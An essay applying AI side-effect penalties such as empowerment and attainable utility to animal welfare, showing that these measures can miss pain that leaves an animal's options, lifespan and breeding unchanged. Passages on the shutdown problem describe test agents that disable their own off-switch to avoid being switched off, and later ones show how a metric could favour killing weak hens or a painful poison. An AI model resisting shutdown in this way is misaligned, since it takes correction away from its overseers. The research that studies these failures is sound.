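Empowerment in its usual form takes one reading, at the end of n steps. Suppose an animal can choose among N outcomes that it can tell apart, and that it may die first from a cause it cannot influence. If it dies, its choice leaves no trace. The choice therefore gets through with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, and the capacity of this channel is

E = (1 − h)ⁿ · log₂ N

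The next table uses the same invented death rates for an animal with eight dens, which would have 3 bits of empowerment if it could not die.

| Days ahead | Bits at h = 0.0005 | Bits at h = 0.001 | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.99 | 2.97 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 1.82 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| 1,386 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Looking further ahead helps only up to a point, because with or without the stressor the animal is almost certainly alive after ten days and dead after 10,000. The loss is largest at about 1,386 days, which is ln 2 divided by the original daily risk of death, 0.0005. By then, half of the animals would have died without the stressor and three quarters with it. As the increase in risk gets smaller, this horizon moves towards the animal's average remaining life, which is 2,000 days here.

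The best horizon therefore differs between species. For an insect with a 5% daily risk of death, the effect of doubling that risk is clearest about 13 days ahead. A planner that used 1,386 days for every animal would calculate zero empowerment for the insect, with or without the harm.

Dividing the loss by the original figure would remove the peak, since the animal loses 99% of its bits at 10,000 days. But the original figure there is only 0.02 bits, and it is sensitive to errors in the estimated risk. If the original risk were 0.00055 instead of 0.0005, the figure would be 39% lower.

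The formula also assumes that the animal cannot choose to die. Suppose it can walk to any of its eight dens or onto a railway line where a train is certain to kill it. If the model's sensor has a reading for "dead", the animal has nine outcomes and 3.17 bits. Fencing off the railway would then count as a loss of 0.17 bits. To avoid this, a modeller would have to leave death out of the list of outcomes.

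Two recent versions of empowerment reduce the dependence on a single endpoint. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) measures the state at a random moment. Each step has a probability of 1 − γ of being that moment if it has not already come, so γ sets the horizon, as it does for attainable utility. If the animal's choice of den takes effect at once, its empowerment is 3 bits multiplied by the probability that it is still alive when the state is measured. Doubling the risk of death then lowers empowerment by 0.13 bits at γ = 0.99, 0.50 bits at 0.999 and 0.23 bits at 0.9999. The measured loss still peaks at a horizon of roughly 1,400 days, but it shrinks much more slowly beyond that than it does with a fixed endpoint. At an effective horizon of 10,000 days, it is about eleven times as large as with a fixed endpoint.

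Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, add up the empowerment at every horizon, giving less weight to each later one. In the example with eight dens, their "discounted empowerment" falls by almost the same percentages as attainable utility. It has no best horizon, because each later horizon adds to the earlier ones without replacing them. They devised the measure to prepare software agents for new tasks in small grid worlds, so applying it to an animal's lifespan is an extrapolation.

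### What a long horizon hides

A horizon long enough to register a shorter life can fail to register an injury that slows an animal down. For example, an animal near the centre of a fenced field of 10 by 10 cells might move one cell per step when healthy and one cell every two steps when lame. The table, which is also illustrative, shows how many cells the animal can reach and how many bits it loses when lame.

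| Steps ahead | Cells within reach, healthy | Cells within reach, lame | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 13 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 100 | 59 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 100 | 95 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An animal that starts in a corner needs more time, but even a lame one can reach every cell within 36 steps. At 36 steps or more, both animals score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever they start.

Salge and colleagues describe this effect in their maze of 100 squares, where looking 100 steps ahead makes every position equally good. They call it the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because a being that can do everything finds no situation better than another. In a grid world from Schneider and colleagues, a horizon of 32 steps is enough to make the map mostly uniform.

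The measured loss from lameness disappears at long horizons because of the fence. On open ground with no edge, halving an animal's speed cuts the area it can reach to about a quarter, a loss of about 2 bits at any long horizon. A planner looking far ahead would therefore be more likely to miss lameness in a paddock than on a plain.

Discounted empowerment still reflects some of the loss because it includes the short horizons. In an infinite sum where each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, lameness removes about 21% of the total. With a factor of 0.999, it removes only 0.3%. The loss in bits is larger at 0.999, but it is a smaller share of the total because the sum gives weight to thousands of later steps at which both animals can reach the whole field.

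Attainable utility has a related weakness, in that delay barely affects it when discounting is weak. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures how easily an agent can reach each possible state. Without discounting, the measure records only the chance of ever getting there. With discounting, a state that takes N steps to reach counts for γᴺ. If food is ten cells away, the healthy animal needs 10 steps and the lame one 20. At γ = 0.9, reaching the food counts for 0.35 for the healthy animal and 0.12 for the lame one. At γ = 0.999, the values are 0.990 and 0.980.

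The loss does not fade if the reward function rewards every trip. A lame animal that has to fetch food repeatedly can make only half as many trips, so its attainable utility falls by at least half, however long the horizon is. For slow, lasting injuries, a designer should therefore choose reward functions that accumulate, such as food per day, rather than ones the animal can satisfy once.

The horizon also affects which places a measure would protect. Ji and colleagues calculated empowerment in a grid world whose two halves meet at a narrow door. With a short horizon (γ = 0.5), empowerment was high at the door and in the middle of each half. With a longer horizon (γ = 0.95), it was highest around the door, from which an agent can quickly reach either side. If a hedgehog used two gardens joined by a gap in a fence, a planner with either horizon would give weight to the gap, but only the one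 with the longer horizon would rank closing it as clearly worse than paving the middle of a lawn.

Even when a long horizon is the right choice, it may require too much computation. Jung and colleagues point out that a single step is usually too short for empowerment to mean much, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with each further step. With five actions, there are about 1.5 × 10²⁵ sequences of 36 steps. In a world without randomness, a program can count the cells the animal can reach, but with noisy outcomes it has to compare what the sequences lead to. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most, then builds longer ones from where those end. The survival formula above avoids the problem by unrealistically assuming that the animal has the same eight choices however far ahead one looks.

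### Harm that arrives later

The one-step comparison in Turner and colleagues' penalty hardly registers a harm that the AI could still reverse, because it assumes that the AI will pursue each auxiliary goal perfectly from the next step on. Suppose an AI opens a sluice that will flood a water vole's burrow in five days unless the AI closes it. The only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for each day that the burrow is dry. On the first day, the AI could still close the sluice in time, so its attainable utility stays the same and the penalty is zero. On each later day, the AI leaves the sluice open by doing nothing, which never carries a penalty, so the burrow floods without the AI being penalized at all.

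In an example from the work on attainable-utility penalties, people are about to switch off an AI, which will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. The auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every step that the AI stays on. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ), and waiting a step before disabling it is worth γ/(1 − γ). These values differ by only 1, but the AI's real choice is between staying on forever and shutting down, which differ by 250 when γ = 0.996.

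They suggest correcting this with rollouts, which simulate what follows if the AI does nothing more. The AI simulates opening the sluice and then doing nothing for several days, simulates doing nothing from the start, and compares its attainable utilities at the ends of the two simulations. If the rollouts last nine days, the burrow ends up flooded in the first and dry in the second, so opening the sluice carries a large penalty. If they last three days, it is still dry in both. The designer therefore has to choose the rollout length, which is another horizon.

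Turner and colleagues tested this on the shutdown problem in a grid world called Correction. The version of the AI with the one-step comparison disabled its off-switch unless λ was above 1, and at that setting it never ended an episode by reaching its goal in any of the grid worlds. The version with rollouts left the switch alone and still did well in the other four worlds. The length of the rollouts made no difference as long as they covered the relevant events. The version with rollouts also had a perfect model of its world, while the other had to learn by trial and error, but Turner and colleagues attribute the failure to the one-step comparison. Correction only tests a delayed gain for the AI, but the same arithmetic applies to a delayed loss for somebody else.

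Krakovna and colleagues object in their 2018 paper that comparing the two simulations at a single later step misses anything that happens afterwards. They instead take a weighted average over all later steps, multiplying the weight by γ at each step. A harm d steps away keeps γᵈ of its full weight. The flooded burrow keeps 59% of its weight at γ = 0.9 and 98% at γ = 0.996. With daily steps and γ = 0.996, a breeding failure three years after a bird heard traffic noise in the nest would keep about 1%.

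An animal-centred measure has less need of rollouts, because a vole cannot close a sluice. The vole's attainable utility falls as soon as the water starts to rise, provided the modeller assumes that the AI will leave the sluice open. If the modeller assumes that the AI will do whatever is best for the vole from the next day on, the loss disappears again. The modeller therefore has to specify the AI's later behaviour, even though the measure is about the vole.

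These delays are one reason to choose a high γ, and Turner and colleagues found another when they varied it. Low values led to a substantial penalty just for moving about, because the attainable utilities then depended heavily on the AI's immediate surroundings. For the AI outside the storeroom, waiting a step instead of going in changes the scaled penalty by (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.004 at γ = 0.996, 0.11 at 0.9 and 1 at 0.5. Locking the door for ever gives a scaled penalty of 1 at every γ, so at γ = 0.5 the formula gives a step gained or lost the same weight as losing the room permanently.

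Very high values of γ caused a different problem. In the grid world where the AI could wedge a crate into a corner, results were best at about γ = 0.996 and worsened as γ approached 1, because the AI needed more experience to learn its attainable utilities. A planner that uses γ = 0.9999 to register lifespans might have the same difficulty if it had to learn by trial and error. For survival, it could avoid this by putting biologists' estimates of death rates directly into the formula.

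Rollouts still miss some delayed harms. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an AI has to open the front door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the AI shuts the door behind it. The rollout penalizes the AI for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door later. Once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the AI gains nothing by shutting the door. A farm robot that has to drive through a gate would likewise have no reason to stop the sheep from following it onto the road.

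Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the present with a world in which the AI had done nothing from the beginning. The sheep are safe in that world, so the robot has a reason to shut the gate. But the same baseline can lead an AI to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Penalizing only losses does not always prevent this. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent penalized with the 2018 paper's reachability measure put the vase back, although that measure counts only losses. It counts every state that becomes harder to reach, including states in which the vase is broken.

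A penalty on losses in a lamb's own attainable utility should give the AI no reason to undo a rescue, as long as no reward function rewards the lamb's death. If the AI pulls the lamb out of a flood, the lamb is better off than in the comparison world. But the lamb drowned in the comparison world, so its baseline value is zero. The penalty would therefore not apply to anything the AI later did to the lamb, or to any other animal whose life it had saved.

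### Fewer young

An individual animal's empowerment includes breeding as one more thing it can choose to do. Suppose a badger can use any of eight setts and can raise a litter or not in each, and its sensor records where it is and whether it has cubs. It can reach 16 outcomes, so its empowerment is 4 bits. Sterilizing it removes 1 bit, the most that losing a yes-or-no choice can remove. If stress reduces its litter from five cubs to three, its empowerment stays the same, because it can still choose between having cubs and having none.

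A higher risk that a breeding attempt fails completely does lower the badger's empowerment, because its choice has less influence on the result. In an illustrative case where its attempts succeed nine times out of ten, the badger has 0.76 bits of control over whether it has cubs. If they succeed six times out of ten, it has 0.41 bits. Two stressors that reduce the badger's lifetime number of cubs equally could therefore lower its empowerment by different amounts, if one shrinks every litter and the other wipes out some litters entirely.

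Attainable utility can count the young directly. If an animal raises b young per day on average, and the reward function gives 1 for each, the survival formula becomes

V = b / (1 − γ(1 − h))

A 40% fall in b, like the one among the sparrows that heard predators, lowers V by 40% at every γ. A penalty with a short horizon can therefore register a drop in the number of young even when it would miss a halved lifespan. This holds less well for animals that breed seasonally. If the next season is 300 days away and γ is 0.99 per day, the young count for only 5% of their full weight, and losing some of them would add little to a penalty that sums several reward functions.

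Using a reward function for young also assumes that having young is good for the parent, which may be false. Under such a function, neutering a cat would count as a severe loss, even if the cat then lived longer and fought less.

Relying on empowerment instead of reward functions would not solve this. Ji and colleagues prove that, in worlds with separate, countable states, empowerment sets a minimum on how much an agent can expect to gain by choosing the best of its skills for a randomly drawn goal. The proof assumes that the draw treats all states alike. When rewards depend on only a few states, as they do for breeding, an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment and gain almost nothing from it. For example, a bird that can reach a thousand perches but has no mate has about 10 bits of empowerment and no prospect of young.

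A designer could instead measure a whole population, but would then need a way to combine the individual measurements. The next table compares two invented flocks and shows what happens to the free flock if poor breeding reduces it to 600. The last column uses a formula from Heitzig and Potham.

| Flock | Hens | Average bits | Sum of bits | Heitzig and Potham's aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caged, 1 bit each | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | −12.3 |
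| Free, 3 bits each | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | −7.0 |
| Free, after poor breeding | 600 | 3 | 1,800 | −6.2 |

The average ranks the free hens highest but does not change just because there are fewer of them. It could rise if the remaining hens had more room. An AI could also raise it by killing the hens with the fewest options, such as the old and the lame.

The sum registers the fall in numbers, and for a declining wild species it may be the most useful of the three. But it ranks the 10,000 caged hens above the 1,000 free ones, and would do the same for any number of caged hens above 3,000. Adding up happiness leads to the same difficulty: a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Derek Parfit called this the "Repugnant Conclusion".

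Heitzig and Potham designed their aggregate for people, and wanted it to protect those with the least power. If individual i has Iᵢ bits, the aggregate is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·Iᵢ)

where ξ sets how strongly the formula favours equality. The table uses ξ = 1. At that setting, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one of them can make up for the other losing that bit. In the table, the formula ranks the free hens above the caged ones, as the average does.

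Adding any individual with limited power lowers this aggregate, however well off that individual is. The free flock therefore scores better after poor breeding than before it, and an empty field would score infinitely well. This happens because Heitzig and Potham deliberately chose that adding an all-powerful person should change nothing, so an absent hen counts the same as a hen with unlimited power. A modeller could stop the formula from favouring killing by keeping dead hens on the list with 0 bits each, but that would not help with chicks that never hatch, who were never on it. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, when people apply their theory on a very large scale.

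It would be safer to report the number of animals and the spread of bits of empowerment among them separately, because every way of combining the two here hides something important. But a penalty requires a single figure for each plan, and a baseline to compare it with. Before anyone builds either farm there are no hens, so the sum of their empowerment is zero. A penalty on losses in that sum would apply to neither farm. A penalty on absolute change would be larger for the 10,000 caged hens than for the 1,000 free ones. That ranking looks right, but the same penalty would be smallest for a farm with 1,000 caged hens.

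## Why some suffering cannot register at any horizon

A designer who wanted to catch both lameness and early death could have the planner calculate an animal's losses at several horizons and act on the largest. A short horizon would detect the lameness, and a long one the higher risk of death. This works for any harm that causes a clear loss at some horizon, even if the loss is tiny at all the others, but it fails when the calculated loss is zero at every horizon. Raising λ doesn't help either, because any multiple of zero is zero. The definitions of empowerment and attainable utility are enough to prove that such harms exist.

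### Painful outcomes give as many bits as comfortable ones

Written out in full, the mutual information between an animal's action a and its later sensor reading s is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) · p(s | a) · log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)], summed over all actions and readings

The formula uses the probability of each reading and nothing else about it. Suppose a harm turns every reading s into a new reading f(s), and never turns two different readings into the same one. After each action, the new reading has the same probability as the old one it replaced. Every term in the sum therefore stays the same, and

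I(A; f(S)) = I(A; S)

This holds for every way of choosing actions, so it also holds for the maximum, which is empowerment.

Pain can be a change of this kind. Suppose a pest-control robot dusts all eight of an animal's dens with a powder that makes its skin burn while it is inside but does no damage. Even if the model's sensor detects pain, the powder only changes the reading "first den, comfortable" to "first den, burning", and likewise for the other seven. The eight dens give log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment whether they are comfortable or painful. As long as the powder doesn't change which dens the animal can reach in n steps, for any n, its empowerment is the same at every horizon. Measuring at a random moment or adding up empowerment over many horizons doesn't reveal a difference either.

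Salge and colleagues list task-independence among the main features of empowerment, meaning that its calculation uses no goal or outside reward. The proof depends on this feature. If the animal could also switch the burning on and off in each den, it would have 16 outcomes and 4 bits of empowerment. The formula would then rank dens with optional burning above comfortable ones, just as it ranks escapable shock above no shock.

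The proof does not cover pain that makes outcomes harder to tell apart. If the burning were so bad that the animal no longer noticed which den it was in, its empowerment would fall to zero. But pain need not have this effect, because brains partly separate what a stimulus is from how good or bad it feels. *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* (Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues, 2018) describes a group of neurons in the mouse amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, that responded to painful heat, cold and pin pricks. When the researchers silenced the neurons that pin pricks had activated, the mice still detected painful stimuli and pulled their paws away, but they made less effort to tend the paw or escape.

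Fruit flies provide similar evidence. *From perception to valence* (Christie, Dadyala and colleagues, 2025) identified a pair of neurons that make sweet tastes attractive. Flies with these neurons silenced still preferred sugar to bitter quinine, though less strongly, so they could evidently tell the two apart. Activating the neurons while flies fed on plain agar, or even on quinine, made them return to that food more often. The researchers inferred valence from what the flies approached and drank, which does not establish that flies feel anything. Still, both experiments suggest that a nervous system can change the valence of a stimulus while the animal still recognises it, which is what the proof requires.

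### When every goal produces the wrong outcome

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about "goal revelation", their term for the mutual information between a person's hidden goal and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching those states.

Empowerment, by contrast, links actions to later states, takes the maximum over every possible way of acting, and involves no goals. Goal revelation depends on how the person would actually pursue each goal and on how likely we assume each goal to be. With N equally likely goals, it cannot exceed log₂ N bits. It also cannot exceed empowerment, if we calculate empowerment over the whole sequence of states and let the person respond to events along the way.

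Empowerment and goal revelation can differ greatly. In one example, an assistant can either give a person control of seven switches that are irrelevant to all four of the person's possible goals, or help with the goals. Over three steps, the switches provide 9 bits of empowerment and no goal revelation. Helping provides only 3.7 bits of empowerment but 2 bits of goal revelation, the most that four goals allow.

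Their result on relabelling starts with an interface that gives a person whichever of two goals they pursue 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the outcomes, so that pursuing either goal produces the other, the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero. Goal revelation remains 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still work out the goal from the outcome. The proof covers any number of goals, and every goal fails if the rearrangement leaves none with its own outcome. Empowerment has the same weakness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite an observation by Reddy, Levine and Dragan that shuffling the keys of an interface does not change the information that passes from a user's commands to the next state.

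The swap assumes that the person keeps acting as before. A dog whose food and water bowls were swapped would soon learn the new arrangement, so this harm would usually be temporary for an animal that can learn. The burning dens are worse in this respect, because nothing the animal could learn would get it a comfortable den.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only measures of goal attainment can guarantee that people keep the power to attain their goals. Heitzig and Potham's measure registers the swap, because it adds up the chances of success. But it would not necessarily register the burning dens. If there are eight possible goals, each to be in a different den, the animal has 3 bits of power before and after the dusting. If there are 16, one for being in each den in comfort and one for being in each den in pain, the animal can attain the eight comfortable ones before the dusting and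 the eight painful ones after it, which again gives 3 bits both times. This follows from their neutrality axiom, under which power depends on how well an individual could attain its possible goals, not on which goals they are.

### Pain outside the model and pain inside it

A different proof applies to attainable utility. If the reward depends only on the state, the attainable utility V of a state s satisfies

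V(s) = R(s) + γ · max over actions a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where R is the reward function and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Nothing else enters the equation.

Suppose a full description of an animal has two parts, x and p. The model includes x, which covers things such as the animal's health, its position and the food nearby, but leaves out p, the animal's pain. Suppose also that pain has no effect on how x changes. We can calculate V by starting with zero for every state and applying the equation repeatedly, which extends the horizon by one step each round. The starting values don't depend on p. If one round's values don't depend on p, neither do the next round's, because the rewards and transition probabilities depend only on x. Attainable utility is therefore the same with or without the pain, for every reward function the model can express and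 every γ.

For example, a robot groom might brush a pony with stiff wires that hurt it but never break its skin. If the pony then walks, eats and sleeps exactly as it would have after a soft brush, both brushes lead to the same x, and each auxiliary reward function contributes |Q − Q| = 0 to the difference between them. This is true whether the designer measures the robot's attainable utilities or the pony's.

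Adding pain to the state doesn't change the penalty if none of the reward functions depends on pain. Turner and colleagues draw their auxiliary rewards at random, giving every state a number between 0 and 1, so painful and comfortable states would usually get different numbers. The penalty would then register a change in pain, but it wouldn't distinguish an increase from a decrease.

Suppose that the pony is either permanently comfortable or permanently in pain, and that nothing else about it varies. The average difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/3, and the average of one such number is 1/2. With many random reward functions, the scaled penalty for moving the pony from comfort to pain is therefore about 2γ/3, or 0.66 at the default γ of 0.996. The penalty is the same for moving it from pain to comfort, or for permanently repainting its stall if the state includes the colour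 of the walls.

Penalizing only losses would not fix this. Half of the random reward functions assign less reward to pain than to comfort and half assign more, so hurting the pony and relieving its pain would each carry a penalty of about 0.33. A penalty on losses can protect an animal only if the reward functions already reflect what is good for it.

### Harms that stay hidden

These proofs cover several kinds of harm. The simplest is a constant pain that no action can alter, such as an old cat's headache that is equally bad whatever the cat does. A sensor reading that never varies carries no information about the cat's actions, so adding the headache to the sensor doesn't change the cat's empowerment. The cat's attainable utilities also stay the same unless a reward function scores the headache. If the headache made the cat slower or less alert, the measures might change, but only because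 of the lost speed or alertness.

The burning dens and the wire brush change only valence. The animal can do the same things in the same places with the same results, but it feels worse. Unlike the headache, this kind of pain can come and go.

A painful death can also score the same as a painless one. Suppose two poisons each paralyse a rat at once and stop its heart ten minutes later. One also knocks the rat unconscious at once, while the other leaves it awake and in pain. In both cases the rat can do nothing for those ten minutes, so its empowerment is zero, and any reward function based on what it does or how long it lives gives the same total.

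If the painful poison did not paralyse the rat, it would score better on these measures, because a rat that stays awake and mobile for ten minutes has more options than one that loses consciousness at once. An AI that had to kill rats while preserving their options for as long as possible would therefore choose the painful poison.

### Pain followed by full recovery

Pain that leaves no lasting damage is harder to classify, because it may register at a short horizon if it interferes with movement. Suppose a hare can reach any of eight resting places in five minutes, and a drone's electric shock gives it a cramp that stops it moving for ten minutes, after which it recovers completely. With one-minute steps, the hare has 0 bits of empowerment instead of 3 at any horizon from 5 to 14 minutes. From 15 minutes onwards, it has 3 bits, the same as a hare that never had a cramp.

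If each step lasts a day, the whole episode falls between two readings, and no value of n will reveal it, though shorter steps would. But if the shock hurts just as much without causing a cramp, the hare can still reach all eight places on time, and no length of step or horizon will register the pain. Even if the hare lies still because moving hurts, the usual formula still counts every journey it could make.

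When a measure does detect a temporary harm, it may be registering only the immobility. A painless sedative that kept the hare still for ten minutes would produce the same figures as the cramp. This can lead a planner to choose the more painful option. Suppose a robot vet has to pull out a ferret's broken tooth. It can hold the ferret still for five minutes without pain relief, or give it an anaesthetic that keeps it asleep for two hours. The ferret recovers fully either way. With a reward of 1 for each minute the ferret is free to move, k minutes of immobility reduce its attainable utility by a fraction of 1 − γᵏ.

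| γ per minute | Effective horizon | Loss if awake, 5 minutes | Loss if asleep, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 minutes | 41% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 100 minutes | 4.9% | 70% |
| 0.999 | about 17 hours | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.9999 | about a week | 0.05% | 1.2% |

The anaesthetic counts as the greater harm at every γ. Changing the horizon alters the size of the error but never reverses the ranking.

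### Does evolution make such harms rare?

One could reply that these cases, though possible in theory, should be rare in real animals. If pain evolved as a signal of threats to survival, as Salge and colleagues suggest, it should usually accompany damage or danger, which the measures can register.

The mouse research supports part of this reply. Corder and colleagues let mice explore a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Ordinary mice quickly learned to avoid both ends. When the researchers silenced the pain neurons of other mice, those mice went to the ends more often and stayed longer. In the wild, they could have lost their paws by doing this. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a review of pain research, describes the emotional response to painful stimuli as necessary for adaptive behaviour.

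But the experiment also suggests that pain protects mice by influencing their choices. Both groups could walk anywhere on the track, but they differed in where they chose to go. Empowerment and attainable utility ignore an animal's actual choices, so they can register a burnt paw but not the pain that would have kept the mouse away from the heat. They therefore leave out the main way pain contributes to fitness.

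The reply therefore depends on how often pain and fear occur without an injury or a real threat, which may be common even in the wild. Suppose fleeing reduces an animal's fitness by 1 unit, and failing to flee from a real predator reduces it by 100. Fleeing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above about 1%. An animal that flees from every sound above that threshold will mostly flee when there is no predator, and may be afraid each time. Pain can also be suppressed when the threat is real. *Pain Perception and Modulation* describes a brain pathway that helps to do this in life-threatening situations, so that pain does not interfere with the animal's response. Natural selection favours pain when it improves behaviour, so pain tracks injury less closely than the reply assumes.

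Artificial selection weakens the connection further, because the breeder decides which animals have young. If a breeder selects for one trait, other traits that share some of its genes change as well. The standard formula for the change in the second trait per generation is

change = i · hₓ · hᵧ · r · σ

Here i is the intensity of selection, hₓ and hᵧ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and σ is the standard deviation of the second trait. Suppose a breeder selects pigeons for unusual feathers, and the genes responsible also tend to make their skin sore. If i = 1 (breeding from about the best 38% of the birds), both heritabilities are 0.36 and r = 0.3, soreness rises by 0.11 standard deviations per generation. If these numbers stayed the same, it would rise by about 2.2 standard deviations in 20 generations. In the wild,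 sore birds might feed less and leave fewer young, which would slow or reverse the trend. A breeder who provides food and shelter removes much of that disadvantage, so the sorest birds could have the most offspring.

The measures can still register some painful traits produced by breeding. A dog bred for a body shape that deforms its hips may be in pain, but it may also walk badly, which would lower its empowerment. Selective breeding makes the number of young a poor sign of welfare, but whether the animal's options also fail to reveal the pain depends on the trait.

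An unfamiliar environment can make an animal afraid when it is safe, without any genetic change. Suppose a pet mouse can smell a cat that will never be able to get into its tank. The smell would have been a useful warning to the mouse's ancestors, but this mouse is in no danger. Wild sparrows raised fewer young when they heard recordings of predators, so a false alarm can still register through its effect on breeding. If nobody breeds the mouse, though, its fear can't have that effect. Long-term fear might shorten its life, but the effect could easily be too small for biologists to have detected.

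Damage to the nervous system has a similar result. Corder and colleagues injured a leg nerve in some of their mice, and the response of the pain neurons to a light touch nearly quadrupled. Forty-two days after a nerve injury, silencing the neurons that responded to light touch made the mice try much less to escape or tend the paw, though they pulled it away just as quickly. A measure might register the original injury if it weakened the leg. But each later touch could add pain without adding damage, so a robot that handled such a mouse every day would incur no further penalty.

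Evolution therefore gives some reason to expect that severe pain in wild animals will often register in the measures. That reason is much weaker for animals bred or kept by people. Even if suffering that doesn't register is rare in nature, that would be little reassurance, because an AI looking for the cheapest plan with a low penalty will leave out pain relief whenever it costs money and omitting it carries no penalty.

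### Adding feelings to the model

A more direct solution is to include the animal's affective state in the model and reward the absence of suffering. Formally, this works. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a version of their method for an AI that acts at the same time as others. On every step, the AI receives

α₁ · r₁ + Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(rᵢⱼ) · rᵢⱼ

As before, each α is a caring coefficient and P is a probability that the AI assigns. The letter i indexes the other agents, and j indexes the reward functions each agent might have. The AI therefore receives a share of the reward it believes the others are getting.

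Suppose that one possible reward function for the rat subtracts a point for each minute in pain. The poison that leaves it awake then scores −10, and the other scores 0. If the planner assigns a 70% chance to the first poison hurting and a 30% chance to it causing no loss, that poison's expected score is −7. The formula counts pain while it is happening, so the pain counts even though the rat can do nothing about it and both poisons kill it at the same time. The formula also takes the other agents' behaviour as fixed, so pain that affects only the animal's choices still counts. The cat's headache, the burning dens and the ferret's five minutes without pain relief would all register.

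But someone has to supply the reward functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say that this version assumes access to them, whereas their earlier versions assumed access to value functions. Measuring options was appealing in large part because it avoided the need for such knowledge. Heitzig and Potham, for example, wanted to avoid relying on people's actual goals, which change and may be impossible to identify. Yang and colleagues contrast empowerment, which makes no assumptions about goals, with a "value-laden" measure of harm that compares how well off someone is with and without the AI's action. Scoring pain makes a penalty value-laden in this sense.

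A designer could introduce valence less openly through the list of possible goals. Suppose the list in Heitzig and Potham's measure has one goal for being in each of eight dens and another for being in each den without pain. The animal then has 4 bits of power when the dens are comfortable and 3 when they burn. The neutrality axiom still holds, because the valence comes from leaving out the eight goals of being in a den and in pain. For people, Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what large language models have learned about human goals. Such a list would presumably include many more goals of being free from pain than of being in pain. For a carp or an octopus, a model would mostly repeat people's guesses about the animal.

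The AI could also project its own rewards onto animals. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* tests this with a simulated robot that shares a room with a cat. Each can injure the other, and the robot gets 1 point for every step it stays in working order. Robots that gave more weight to the cat's imagined reward injured it less often. But the robot missed out on points only when it stopped working, so it would have had no reason to spare the cat pain that didn't disable the cat.

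Inferring rewards from an animal's choices can show which of two situations it prefers, but not whether both are bad. Turner and colleagues note that adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the best behaviour. A cat with a constant headache would therefore make the same choices as a cat without one, if both always chose well. An experimenter could learn about the headache by offering a painkiller, but then the cat would have an action that altered its pain.

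Recordings of brain activity may eventually help detect such suffering. Corder and colleagues distinguished painful stimuli from pleasant, harmless and otherwise unpleasant ones by patterns of activity in the mouse amygdala. Greater activity in the pain neurons correlated with stronger attempts to escape, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.58 in different groups of mice. The method required a miniature microscope on each mouse's head, and the researchers relied on behaviour to interpret the recordings. The method would need separate testing in other species, especially those without a comparable amygdala.

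A designer needs to know only that a procedure hurts, not everything the animal feels, to make the penalty larger for causing pain than for relieving it, and people often know this much about mammals. But adding one reward function for freedom from pain to Turner and colleagues' default of 30 random ones would make little difference. If all of them can depend on pain and the penalty counts only losses, the random functions add 30/6 = 5 units on average, whether the AI hurts an animal or relieves its pain. The new function adds 1 unit for hurting it and nothing for relieving it, so the total is 6 for hurting and 5 for relieving. If the penalty counts absolute change, both totals are 11. The designer would have to give the new function far more weight than the others, or remove the random functions from the part of the penalty that concerns the animal.

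## Harms to farmed animals that options, lifespan and breeding do not reveal

Rewarding an AI for keeping animals free of suffering requires knowing what makes them suffer. Researchers have tested this directly for several farm practices, so we can compare their results with the practices' effects on movement, survival and breeding. In one case, keeping the animals hungry improves both survival and breeding.

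### Hungry hens that live longer and lay more

*Welfare of broilers on farm*, a 2023 scientific opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), covers broilers, which are chickens bred for meat. Farmers normally slaughter a fast-growing broiler at about 37 days, well before sexual maturity. Its parents, the broiler breeders, have similar genes and the same large appetite, but they must live long enough to produce chicks. *The effect of feed and water provision strategies* gives their lifespan as 60 to 70 weeks. If they eat as much as they want, they become obese, develop heart and leg problems and lose fertility. Farmers therefore ration their food, most severely while the birds are growing. According to a later EFSA opinion, *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, growing breeders may get only 20% to 25% of what they would eat freely.

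EFSA's broiler opinion concludes that every form of feed restriction in use causes prolonged hunger and that no known practice fully eliminates it. Rationed birds pace, peck at empty troughs and drink far more than usual. Their brains show more activity in genes for two signals that increase appetite, and less in a gene for a signal that reduces appetite, than the brains of freely fed birds. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* reports that several measures of stress change in proportion to the severity of the rationing. In *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour*, rationed birds crossed a water barrier to search through wood shavings that held no food.

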